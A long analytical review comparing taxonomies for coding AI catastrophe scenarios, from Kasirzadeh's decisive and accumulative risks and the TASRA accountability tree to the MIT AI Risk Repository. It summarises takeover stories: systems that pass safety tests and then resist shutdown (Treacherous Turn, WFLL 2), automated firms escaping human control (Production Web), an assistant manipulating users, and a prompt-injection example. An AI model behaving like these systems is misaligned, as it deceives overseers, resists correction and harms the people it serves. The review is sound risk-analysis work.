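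Kasirzadeh also doesn't say how long a build-up must last to count as gradual. MISTER takes place in 2040, but her diagram of the two paths has no units on its time axis. There is also no value for a future in which society suffers badly and recovers, because both definitions include an existential catastrophe.

A catastrophe's causal path doesn't determine its outcome. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a sudden nuclear escalation could leave survivors at bare subsistence, while a slow process could end in extinction.

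### Where the path begins

The code can also depend on where in a scenario the coder starts. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the steady build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each addition slightly raises the danger. Cappelen and colleagues give nuclear holocaust as an example of a decisive risk. They don't really disagree, since Kasirzadeh is describing the decades of preparation before the war that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. AI scenarios raise the same problem, since even the paperclip maximiser presumably comes after years of research in which each system was slightly more capable than the last.

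One rule that fits Kasirzadeh's definitions is to ask whether the final event would have caused the catastrophe if it had happened at the start of the scenario. A paperclip maximiser would have been just as deadly in a healthy society, so it is decisive. The attack on the power grids in MISTER would have been terrible even in a world with stable markets and trusted institutions, but that world would have had a much better chance of recovering, so MISTER is accumulative despite its dramatic trigger.

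The rule works less well for another example from Cappelen and colleagues, in which AI systems slowly accumulate power and then destroy humanity all at once. They call this accumulative, and the final attack would have failed at the start, when the systems were weak. But the systems may have grown stronger without society becoming any more fragile, and Kasirzadeh's definition is about disruptions that wear down resilience. Her exact wording makes the scenario decisive if the systems are superintelligent when they attack.

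WFLL 2 poses a similar problem because its systems behave well until they are strong enough to take control. The scheme needs an explicit instruction for these cases, since two careful coders could easily disagree without one.

### A path without a trigger

WFLL 1 is harder to place in the two-way split. In this scenario, people gradually lose their influence over the future to systems that pursue measurable targets. It isn't decisive, because no abrupt event occurs. It also lacks the trigger that the accumulative hypothesis requires, because it has no discrete point of no return, and it lacks the required collapse, because something like modern civilisation may continue. It can still be an existential catastrophe by Kasirzadeh's definition, since a permanent loss of influence could be an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential even if nobody dies.

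Some of her wording is looser than the formal definition. Her abstract describes disruptions "gradually crossing critical thresholds over time", and a society could perhaps cross a threshold without anyone knowing exactly when. However, the fourth stage of her analysis is a rapid change in the whole system, and WFLL 1 has nothing like it. To include the story, a coder would have to drop both the trigger and the collapse from the definition, leaving little except gradual change.

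The pair is therefore not exhaustive, even for existential catastrophes. Kasirzadeh allows for this in her conclusion, where she says that other causal pathways may exist. One candidate, from Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy of existential risks, is a "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or even its core values, possibly over a long time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) discusses this scenario alongside Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

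Other authors have applied the accumulative label more broadly instead of adding a third label. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* repeats the definition, which includes a trigger, but illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic necessities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists enfeeblement and the lock-in of values among its accumulative risks, and neither obviously needs a trigger. It also places both of Kasirzadeh's labels under systemic risk and gives misalignment a separate branch, so a misaligned superintelligence, her standard example of a decisive catastrophe, would probably get neither label.

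Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply "accumulative" to harms from everyday use, even if they don't lead to a catastrophe. In their example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is acceptable on its own, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same interpretation, and the user finds it harder to consider alternatives. They present this as a possibility to investigate and don't claim it is typical. They also argue that risks can be studied both as events and as trajectories, since a trajectory can contain identifiable incidents and contribute to a later catastrophe.

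So two texts labelled "accumulative" may now share little beyond a slow start. For coding, it is better to keep Kasirzadeh's definition narrow and record separately whether the path is sudden or gradual and whether an identifiable event completes the catastrophe.

| Path | An event completes it | No event completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The paperclip maximiser | Impossible |
| Gradual | MISTER | WFLL 1 |

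This gives three usable values, which could be called decisive, accumulative with a trigger, and erosion without a trigger. The table would exclude the everyday harms that Li and colleagues describe unless those harms led to a catastrophe, but a separate variable for the end state could record them.

### Resistance and recovery

Anyone looking for gaps needs to know how unusual accumulative stories are. Kasirzadeh calls the decisive view conventional, but says that not all earlier work takes it and cites four publications from 2022 to 2024 whose authors don't necessarily endorse it. She doesn't cite Christiano's WFLL 1, which was already circulating when Clarke and Martin compared takeover stories in 2021.

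A literature review partly supports her. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that authors frequently describe a disruptive, accelerating technology that arrives suddenly. Almost none of the papers discussed the economic, institutional or material conditions that such a future would depend on. But the review didn't count decisive and accumulative scenarios, and its search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which probably skewed the sample towards stories of sudden takeover. It also excluded blog posts, which contain much of the discussion of takeover scenarios.

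Kasirzadeh gives social conditions far more attention than most of those papers do, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks it is still not enough. He argues that her scenario and similar gradual ones are technologically deterministic, because in them AI advances and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and all feedback reinforces the risk. He considers this implausible because people have often organised against disruptive technology, from the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023.

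This criticism is partly fair. Citizens do resist surveillance in Kasirzadeh's account, and her diagram allows for local recoveries. But in her examples resistance only makes matters worse. Protest leads to more surveillance, and riots deepen the collapse. Nobody in MISTER wins a strike, passes an effective law or switches off a dangerous system. Kasirzadeh doesn't appear to have published a reply.

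Jedlička's alternative is a set of branching paths. Workers who lose their jobs might form an anti-AI movement, while people whose livelihoods depend on AI defend it. Regions could diverge, since the European Union's tradition of social protection may help it absorb job losses better than the United States. He suggests that the mere expectation of superintelligence could provoke a reaction strong enough to prevent it, which he calls a "social singularity". He admits that he hasn't turned these mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios, and he doesn't rule out a long, gradual decline before any revolt.

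His most useful point for a coder is that an accumulation can stop or reverse. A story could follow MISTER until 2039 and then have governments break up the botnets, tax the AI companies and restore trust in elections. Its path would be nearly identical to Kasirzadeh's, but neither of her values would apply because no catastrophe occurs. Coding the direction of each feedback loop, as well as the final state, would show where the two stories diverge.

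## Sorting societal-scale risks by who is responsible

*TASRA* sorts harms by who is accountable for them, while Kasirzadeh's two codes don't record who caused a catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch, who also wrote the flash economy and Production Web stories, published the paper in 2023. They ask whose actions led to a harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

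Critch and Russell classify harms that AI causes at the scale of a society. These include damage to a whole system, such as the financial system, and sufficiently widespread damage to individuals. Most earlier research on such harms had concentrated on a single misaligned AI system. Critch and Russell also wanted to include harms from many interacting AI systems and from deliberate misuse.

### Five questions, six leaves

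The decision tree assesses accountability with five yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. A "no" ends the path at a leaf, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | Leaf if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
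| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
| Were they mainly state actors? | Criminal weaponization (state weaponization if yes) |

Critch and Russell wrote stories for the first four leaves. In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", scientists release a free algorithm that makes predictions about people from their public data. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those people steal because they can't find work, and the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Each arrest makes the next prediction more pessimistic. Nobody is in charge of this cycle, so the story illustrates diffusion of responsibility.

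In "Hate Speech Leak", a social media company generates artificial hate speech to test its filters. The collection leaks, and people use its unusually inventive insults to stir up hatred. The company never expected its test material to affect society, so the harm is "bigger than expected".

The technology company in "The Cynical Email Helper" expects its email assistant to have a large, beneficial effect. The assistant suggests replies to over a billion users and learns that they send more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about the recipient. After some years, much of the population has become distrustful and easily offended, so the harm counts as "worse than expected".

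"Harmful A/B Testing" is about willful indifference. The automated testing system at a company called X-corp finds that the company gains users when existing users cause each other problems that only its products can solve. Some employees object, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy, and an outside audit fails because nobody can interpret the system.

The leaves for weaponization have only short examples. Criminals could adapt delivery drone software to deliver explosives. States could begin with drone battles in which nobody dies and escalate to mass killing.

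### What exhaustive branches guarantee

When Critch announced *TASRA* on the AI Alignment Forum, he called the tree the paper's most important figure and hoped the paper would make a good case for logically exhaustive arguments about risk. As in a fault tree, if the branches are exhaustive at every point, every case must reach a leaf. Yes-or-no questions meet this requirement automatically, because "no" covers everything that "yes" doesn't. Each harm follows only one path, so the leaves are also mutually exclusive.

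This guarantee depends on every question having an answer, and "What did the creators expect?" may not have one if a technology has many unrelated creators. Critch and Russell deal with this by first asking whether there is a unified group of creators. They describe the diffusion leaf as a hedge in case the other five are not exhaustive, which makes it partly a residual category. They also criticise an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention.

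The same problem can arise even within a single company. At X-corp, some employees see the danger while others keep postponing any change, so the company has no single expectation to code. Classifying the story as willful indifference treats the employees' warnings as the company's knowledge, which is reasonable, but a coder would need a rule for it.

A story may also not mention whether the developers foresaw a risk. The coder then can't get past that question, because the tree has no leaf for "unspecified". The simplest fix is to record the answer to each question as well as the final leaf.

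Critch and Russell think even an exhaustive taxonomy is useful only if it helps people find new risks or choose helpful interventions.

Their own tree separates interventions well, because most of its leaves call for different ones. For diffuse harms, they propose institutions that monitor how AI systems interact worldwide. For technologies that spread further than expected, they suggest systems that account for how many copies are running. A person sent to Central Park for lunch by a chatbot may have a relaxing walk, but the park becomes terribly crowded if a million copies give the same advice. Willful indifference calls for regular audits and AI systems that auditors can interpret. Against criminals, they suggest scrambling the code of released software so that nobody can remove its safety checks. The division between criminals and states matters less for choosing interventions, since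 the same protections could stop states that lack strong AI laboratories.

### How the order of questions decides the code

Suppose a gang writes a program to ruin one business rival, but it unexpectedly spreads and shuts down hospitals across the country. In the original tree, the question about impact comes before the question about intent, so this harm is coded as "bigger than expected". If intent came first, it would be coded as criminal weaponization. Both codes are defensible, but a researcher who used the original tree to count criminal harms would miss this one.

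The tree also leaves out the answers to any questions that a path skips. Asking all five questions about every harm would allow 32 combinations of answers, but eight are impossible because creators who expect a substantial risk to society must also expect a major impact on it. The tree sorts the remaining 24 into six leaves, with 12 of them under diffusion of responsibility. If strangers separately added parts to an attack tool out of malice, the resulting harm would share that leaf with the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies erased more than $1 trillion from the US stock market within minutes. A government that introduces a harmful system by mistake gets the same code as a company that does so, because coders ask about state actors only when the creators intended harm.

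The questions can be hard to apply in practice because they are about the technology's creators, while the harm often comes from its users. The company that wrote the delivery-drone software meant no harm, so a coder who follows the questions literally can't classify the case as criminal weaponization. "Bigger than expected" seems to fit just as well, since its description includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype.

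"Self-Fulfilling Pessimism" has the opposite problem. One group of scientists developed the algorithm, so it arguably has a unified creator, and responsibility is diffuse only among its users. Critch and Russell tell a similar story but place it under "bigger than expected". In that story, one team releases a free advice chatbot, which becomes so popular that whole groups of friends quit their jobs or leave college together.

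*TASRA* also gives no firm classification for a real case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users provoked into posting abuse. It suggests "worse than expected" or perhaps criminal weaponization. A rule stating whether the creators' or the users' expectations count would settle most of these cases.

### One leaf for many responsible parties

The fullest example of diffuse responsibility is Production Web, which the takeover grid places among the slow stories with many systems. Researchers publish an algorithm, and competing companies turn it into software that helps managers run their firms. The managers find they can automate almost their entire jobs. Firms that insist on human workers can't match the prices of automated competitors, and eventually almost every company automates fully or closes. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin to supply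 one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Meanwhile, goods get cheaper and the average quality of life rises in almost every country.

Then the companies gradually stop serving people. Auditors can't follow the companies' records, and even board members no longer know whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. *TASRA* leaves open whether people organise a shutdown that brings decades of hardship, fight the companies, or die out before they can act together.

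No unified group created all this, so the first answer settles the code. The coder never has to ask what anyone expected, although several parties in the story would get different codes if they alone were responsible:

| Party | Part in the story | Likely leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Published the algorithm | Bigger or worse than expected |
| Software companies | Sold tools that automate management | Worse than expected |
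| Boards of automated firms | Were concerned but didn't stop the firms in time | Willful indifference, arguably |
| Regulators | Failed to coordinate or to audit effectively | None, because they didn't create the technology |

The first answer can change the story's code even if the harm stays the same. If one company had sold all the management software, there would be a unified creator, and the code would be "worse than expected", or willful indifference if the company had seen the danger. Everything else, including the loss of control and the shortages, could stay the same.

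Timing is also a problem. Nobody seems to expect a serious risk when the software first appears, but the boards are worried later, so a coder has to know which moment counts. Recording each party's expectations separately, much as Le and colleagues do with the actors that a policy affects, would preserve these differences. A version of the story that ended while living standards were rising would still have no code, because the tree starts from a harm.

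### Misuse, accident and structure

Before Critch and Russell, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that AI could do harm without a clear culprit. They objected to the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means people use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious. An accident means an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm and ignore the longer chain of causes.

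A technology can also contribute to a disaster when it works properly and nobody misuses it. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made the war more likely. AI could have a similar effect if it helped states track each other's nuclear missiles and submarines. A state that feared losing its weapons might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

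Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend adding a structural perspective to include such cases, as a complement to misuse and accident rather than a third category. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and preventing an accident means changing an engineer's competence or caution. A risk has structural causes when changing any one person's behaviour would leave it about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

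Coders can imagine each party behaving better in turn, and code the harm as structural if no single change would have made much difference. The Production Web scenario is structural because a firm that refuses to automate only loses its business to firms that automate.

A fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows why structure works better as a separate yes-or-no variable. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

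The crash was an accident with structural causes, so either label alone would omit part of the explanation. One company was clearly accountable for the car, which shows that a risk can have structural causes without responsibility being diffuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts that someone could define a separate category for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries would be vague.

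Negligence is hard to classify too. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader put it between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, thought that "accident" can already imply blame, as it does when people hold Boeing responsible for the failures of the 737 MAX. He thought "structural" suggested that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. If coders interpret the terms in such different ways, two of them could agree on every fact in a story and still choose different labels.

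*TASRA* covers part of this middle ground with its "willful indifference" category, which applies to creators who expect a substantial risk and go ahead anyway. Creators who should have foreseen a risk but didn't still fall under "worse than expected", along with those who took every reasonable precaution.

### Races, organisations and rogue AI systems

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide catastrophic risks by their source:

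- Malicious use is the intentional source. Terrorists might design a pathogen with AI, for instance.
- An AI race is the environmental or structural source. Competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them.
- Organizational risks are the accidental source. A developer with a poor safety culture might leak a dangerous system or ignore internal warnings.
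- Rogue AIs are the internal source. These are systems that pursue harmful goals and that people can't control.

*TASRA*'s tree has no leaf for rogue AIs as actors. In the story "Treacherous Turn", a company trains a system until it passes every safety test, but the system has acquired the goal of preserving itself. It behaves well until shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, then protects its hardware and pursues its own ends. The tree would classify this as "worse than expected", like the email assistant, because the company believed the system was safe. That code would record the company's mistake but not that the system was working against the company.

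Hendrycks and colleagues allow the four sources to overlap and discuss how one can lead to another. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on security, its system leaks, and someone malicious gets hold of it. A coder could justify three of the four codes here. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that someone might deliberately build a power-seeking system, which would be both malicious use and a rogue AI.

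The two schemes also treat states differently. Hendrycks and colleagues put military arms races under competition, even though armies intend their weapons to harm someone. In Critch and Russell's tree, that intent places a case under state weaponization, and the code doesn't record whether competition drove the states to build the weapons.

### The official categories

The nearest thing to an official classification comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. World leaders gave the report its mandate at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It has three categories, with eight topics between them:

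- Malicious use: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment across society and the economy: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

Bengio and colleagues use these categories only to organise the discussion, and state that they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Prompt injection is one example of overlap. Someone hides instructions on a website, and an AI agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues describe this attack alongside unreliable systems because the agent fails, although a malicious person causes the failure.

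Production Web also fits more than one category. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions. They classify the active kind as a malfunction and cover scenarios similar to the passive kind partly under human autonomy, which they classify as a systemic risk. Production Web begins as the passive kind, but by the end people can't stop the companies. This matches their general definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

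Coders also need to be careful with the word "systemic", which the European Union's AI Act uses for general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm. A model that could help terrorists cause a pandemic might therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, but the report would discuss the same danger under malicious use.

The topics change between editions too. The 2026 report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. A researcher who used each edition's topics as codes would record no stories about privacy in 2026, even if authors wrote as many as before.

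### Actors and conditions

Many of the overlaps have the same cause. Some categories name an actor, while others name a condition under which people or systems act.

| Scheme | Categories that name an actor | Categories that name a condition |
|---|---|---|
| The accountability tree | The five leaves with a unified creator | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Misuse, accident, structure | Misuse (a user), accident (a system and, by implication, its engineers) | Structure |
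| Four sources of catastrophe | Malicious use (people), rogue AIs (AI systems) | AI race, organizational risks |
| The official categories | Malicious use (people), malfunctions (AI systems) | Systemic risks |

Organizational risks are a borderline case, because a poor safety culture is a condition but belongs to an identifiable organisation.

An actor and a condition can both explain the same harm. The engineers switched off the brake because they were under pressure. A scheme that makes coders choose between the two will therefore produce disagreements that careful reading can't resolve. It would be better to record who acted, allowing several answers, and to record separately which conditions made the harm more likely. For the leaked system in the example from Hendrycks and colleagues, coders would then list the company and the thief as actors and the race as a condition.

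Conditions are also better suited to coding whole futures, because a structure can produce good results, whereas "misuse", "accident" and "malfunction" already imply that something went wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention that their perspective offers a new way to think about the benefits of AI, though they don't develop the idea. In Production Web, the competition that ends in disaster also makes goods cheaper and improves people's lives in the early years.

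## The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal and domain codes

Slattery and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tried to merge dozens of published taxonomies of AI risk. Some categories, such as "diffusion of responsibility", describe how a harm comes about, while others, such as "noisy training data", name a specific hazard. Neither kind is a subcategory of the other, so they built two schemes and applied both to the same entries. The causal codes record what causes a risk, whether it is intentional and when it occurs. The domain codes record what the risk is about, such as privacy or weapons.

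The resulting database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, is public and still growing. The 2024 version by Slattery and colleagues listed 777 risks from 43 documents. The total rose to 1,612 risks from 65 documents by 2025 and to 1,725 from 74 in their journal version of March 2026.

### From a published sentence to a row of codes

One entry is the risk that the complex tools developers use to build large language models "could bring threats to the developed LLM". Like every other entry, it was found through a search, extracted and coded.

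The main search took place in April 2024 and covered the Scopus index and seven preprint servers. The researchers looked for documents about AI that mentioned a framework, taxonomy or review as well as a risk, harm or hazard. Together with citation searches and expert suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. Machine-learning software ranked them by likely relevance, and the reviewers screened 7,945 before they stopped finding new candidates. The first ranking model placed one of four papers the team already considered essential several thousand records down the list, though a second model found it almost immediately.

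Slattery and colleagues read 91 documents in full, accepted 43 and have since added 31 that experts suggested. To qualify, a document had to focus mainly on classifying AI risks and cover several sectors. They excluded commentaries, book chapters, texts in languages other than English and work on a single kind of risk. A takeover scenario could therefore enter the database only if someone had listed it as a category in a taxonomy.

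Five of the researchers then copied the categories and subcategories into a spreadsheet, along with their descriptions and page numbers. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the public database also links each risk to quotations from the source. Each category or subcategory has its own row, which is the unit of coding.

A single reviewer coded each row from the source's wording, not from what its author might have meant. The toolchain entry has the code "other" for its cause because the sentence allows for exploitation by people or by an AI system. The sentence doesn't mention intent, so the same rule would give "other" for intent too. The domain is easier to code because the subdomain for security vulnerabilities explicitly includes software toolchains.

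Coding risks "as presented" helps keep the researchers' own theories out of the data, but it makes the codes depend on how a source is worded. Slattery and colleagues give the example of an author who holds developers responsible for bias but writes "the model generates…", which leads the coder to record the AI system as the cause. In the 2025 data, coders recorded AI as the cause in 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination and humans in 15%.

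In the journal version, Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused risks with technical standards. But they had warned in 2025 that addressing many risks attributed to AI requires a person to act differently. A biased hiring system, for example, may need a better technical standard or a manager who stops using it, and the code doesn't indicate which.

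Nobody knows yet how reliable the codes are. The researchers say they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply them consistently. They report 91% agreement on which documents to include, based on a trial set of 23 records, but they haven't published a comparable figure for the codes.

The researchers revised the categories several times, using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They began with an existing taxonomy and coded a sample of entries with it. They then looked for common themes among the entries that didn't fit, changed the categories and tried again. This is faster than building a scheme from nothing, though the first taxonomy influences what the coders notice.

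### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Slattery and colleagues developed the causal codes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, which classifies systems by when and why they became dangerous.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Path A | Path C | Path E | Path G |
| After deployment | Path B | Path D | Path F | Path H |

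The first three causes are external to the AI system, and the fourth is internal, as when a system improves itself until it becomes dangerous. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain is an example of path B.

Yampolskiy's "cause" combines two questions, who caused the danger and whether they meant to. The repository's first draft separated them, and three rounds of revision followed:

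1. Three coders found "cause" too vague, because it seemed to include intent and timing as well. They replaced it with "actor". They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor, since coders had only ever used it when there was no actor.
2. Two coders reduced every variable to two main values plus "other".
3. Four experts and prospective users reviewed the result. "Actor" became "entity", because an AI system can be a tool, and nobody would call the gun in a shooting an actor.

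The final scheme keeps Yampolskiy's timing and has the following values.

| Variable | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk |
| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it |
| | Other | It arises between humans and AI, or the source is ambiguous or silent |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
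| | Unintentional | It is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The source doesn't clearly specify intent, or describes both kinds |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment |
| | Post-deployment | It occurs after training and deployment |
| | Other | It occurs in both phases, or the source doesn't specify |

The second round made the scheme simpler but less useful for finding gaps, because "other" replaced the first draft's separate values for "both" and "unclear". For instance, one source describes the electricity, water and rare metals that generative models need, which is clearly a burden both before and after deployment. Another mentions only "resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", which leaves the timing unclear, but the two entries get the same timing code.

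Critch and Russell objected in *TASRA* that Yampolskiy's pathways depend on a system's creators sharing one intention. "On purpose" and "by mistake" have no clear meaning if hundreds of companies and researchers contribute to a technology with different aims. The repository's codes avoid part of this problem because they apply to whichever entity caused the risk, which need not be the creator. For example, a terrorist's misuse of a well-meant system can be coded as human and intentional.

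The coder still has to choose one main entity and one intent. The code "human" covers a lone criminal, a company and a whole industry. A harm with many responsible parties could go under "other", but it would then have the same code as a harm with no stated cause.

The coders don't seem to have used "other" this way even for *TASRA*. In the 2025 data, none of the categories they coded from it has "other" for entity or intent. Unless they left "diffusion of responsibility" uncoded, they must have recorded it as caused by either humans or AI, and as either intentional or unintentional. A variable for the number of responsible parties would address Critch and Russell's objection better than "other" does.

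### How many entries have a complete causal code

The shares have barely changed since 2025, because the latest nine documents added only 90 coded entries.

| Variable | Value | 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 41% | 42% |
| | Human | 39% | 38% |
| | Other | 20% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional | 34% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Other | 31% | About 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 13% | 13% |
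| | Post-deployment | 62% | 62% |
| | Other | 25% | 25% |

An entry has a complete causal code if none of its three values is "other". The separate shares don't determine how many entries meet this condition, but they do set limits. Suppose first that no entry has more than one "other". The incomplete entries then make up as large a share as possible in the 2025 data:

20% + 31% + 25% = 76%, which leaves 24% complete

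If the "other" codes overlap as much as possible, every entry coded "other" for entity or timing is also coded "other" for intent. In that case, 31% of entries are incomplete and 69% are complete. The true share of complete entries is therefore between 24% and 69%, a range too wide to be very useful.

Fortunately, Slattery and colleagues also published the combined figures for 2025. These are the eight cells without a residual value:

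| | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 2% | 4% | Under 2% | 2% |
| Post-deployment | 18% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

They add up to between 51% and 53%, give or take a few points for rounding, so about half of the coded entries have a complete causal code.

Even this is slightly generous. The researchers set aside another 135 entries because the sources gave too little information to code them at all, and these don't count towards "other". If they did, the complete share would fall to just under half. A further 87 entries were not risks by the researchers' definition. (In the journal version, the coded, set-aside and discarded entries fall 22 short of the total.)

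The combined figures also show a correlation that the separate shares don't: post-deployment entries tend to describe deliberate harm by humans or accidental harm by AI systems. If entity, intent and timing were unrelated, each of the four post-deployment cells would hold 8% or 9% of the entries. Instead, deliberate harm by humans has 18% and accidental harm by AI systems has 15%, while accidental harm by humans and deliberate harm by AI systems have 5% each.

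Readers can't identify a gap from the published figures, though, because Slattery and colleagues print a dot for any share under 2%, whether the combination is rare or empty. Seven of the 27 cells in the full grid, which includes the residual categories, have dots.

The residual codes are also unevenly spread. Among entries on the loss of human agency and autonomy, 45% have "other" for entity, the highest share of any subdomain, and 32% have it for both entity and intent. These entries are about people who hand decisions over to AI systems, as they do in WFLL 1. Such a process has no single culprit, so the scheme probably lacks a suitable value for many of these cases. Some of the sources may instead be vague, but it is impossible to tell how many because "other" covers both situations.

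### Everything after deployment

The coders took deployment to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using a product. Any risk that occurs from then on gets the timing value "post-deployment", whether it is a chatbot insulting a customer in its first week or an automated economy running short of oxygen decades later.

Slattery and colleagues accept that several stages might work better than two. In the journal version they add that companies now often deploy, monitor, retrain and update a model in a continuous cycle, so there may be no clear boundary between the stages.

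Even with more stages, the timing code would record only where a system is in its development and deployment. A system that takes over the world during internal testing is coded "pre-deployment" whether this happens in 2027 or 2060. To code a scenario, a researcher also needs to record when events happen and how long they take.

It is also unclear whether the timing code refers to the cause or the harm. One of the researchers' examples of a pre-deployment risk is bad code that creates vulnerabilities in a model. The mistake happens before release, but attackers will usually exploit it afterwards. Similarly, a system can acquire misaligned goals in training and act on them years later. Of the entries on AI systems that pursue their own goals, 19% are pre-deployment, 31% are post-deployment and 49% are "other".

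### Whose intention counts

The repository defines an intentional risk as "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" but doesn't specify who has to expect it. In the paperclip maximiser scenario, for example, the system expects that everyone will die, but its designers don't.

Elsewhere Slattery and colleagues describe intent as a matter of "an entity pursuing a goal", which suggests that the coder should take the viewpoint of whatever caused the risk. The data suggest that this is usually what happened. These are the codes for entries on AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans:

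| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 49% | 7% | 17% |
| Human | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Other | Under 1% | 2% | 16% |

About two thirds of the entries with AI as the entity are therefore intentional. Under the first draft of the scheme they would have been unintentional, because it translated Yampolskiy's "independently", meaning that a system became dangerous by itself, as internal and unintentional.

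The final version is more informative, but the headline figure, that 34% of AI risks are intentional, is easy to misread. Humans are the entity for only about 23 of those 34 percentage points. AI is the entity for another 8 to 10, and the rest are coded as "other". A reader who sees only the headline figure will probably think of criminals, terrorists and oppressive governments.

Reading entity and intent together solves most of this, but not the cases where people and AI systems have different intentions. In "Treacherous Turn", for example, the company means to build a safe system, but the system's own goal is to preserve itself. Separate variables for what the people intended and what the AI system was pursuing would record both.

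### Seven domains, 24 subdomains

The domain codes began as Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language model risks, which had six areas. One researcher tried it on 100 entries and found that those that didn't fit were most often about unsafe or unreliable AI systems, so the team added a seventh domain. They made further changes after another 100 entries, and again after coding all 777.

The shares below are from 2025. The first is the proportion of all entries that fall in a domain, and the second is the proportion of documents with at least one entry in that domain.

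| Domain | Subdomains | Entries | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 71% |
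| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 75% |

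On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, fraud is subdomain 4.2 and weapons are 4.3, but these numbers are reversed in both versions of the paper. Matching subdomains by name avoids confusing the two when combining data from different versions.

The two schemes have opposite rules for an entry that fits more than one value. In the domain scheme, the coder puts it in the single most relevant subdomain. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both misinformation and malicious use, and the researchers acknowledge that many risks overlap like this. In the causal scheme, the coder puts an entry that fits two values in "other". The causal scheme therefore has a large residual category and the domain scheme has none, but this difference is due more to the rules than to how well the categories fit.

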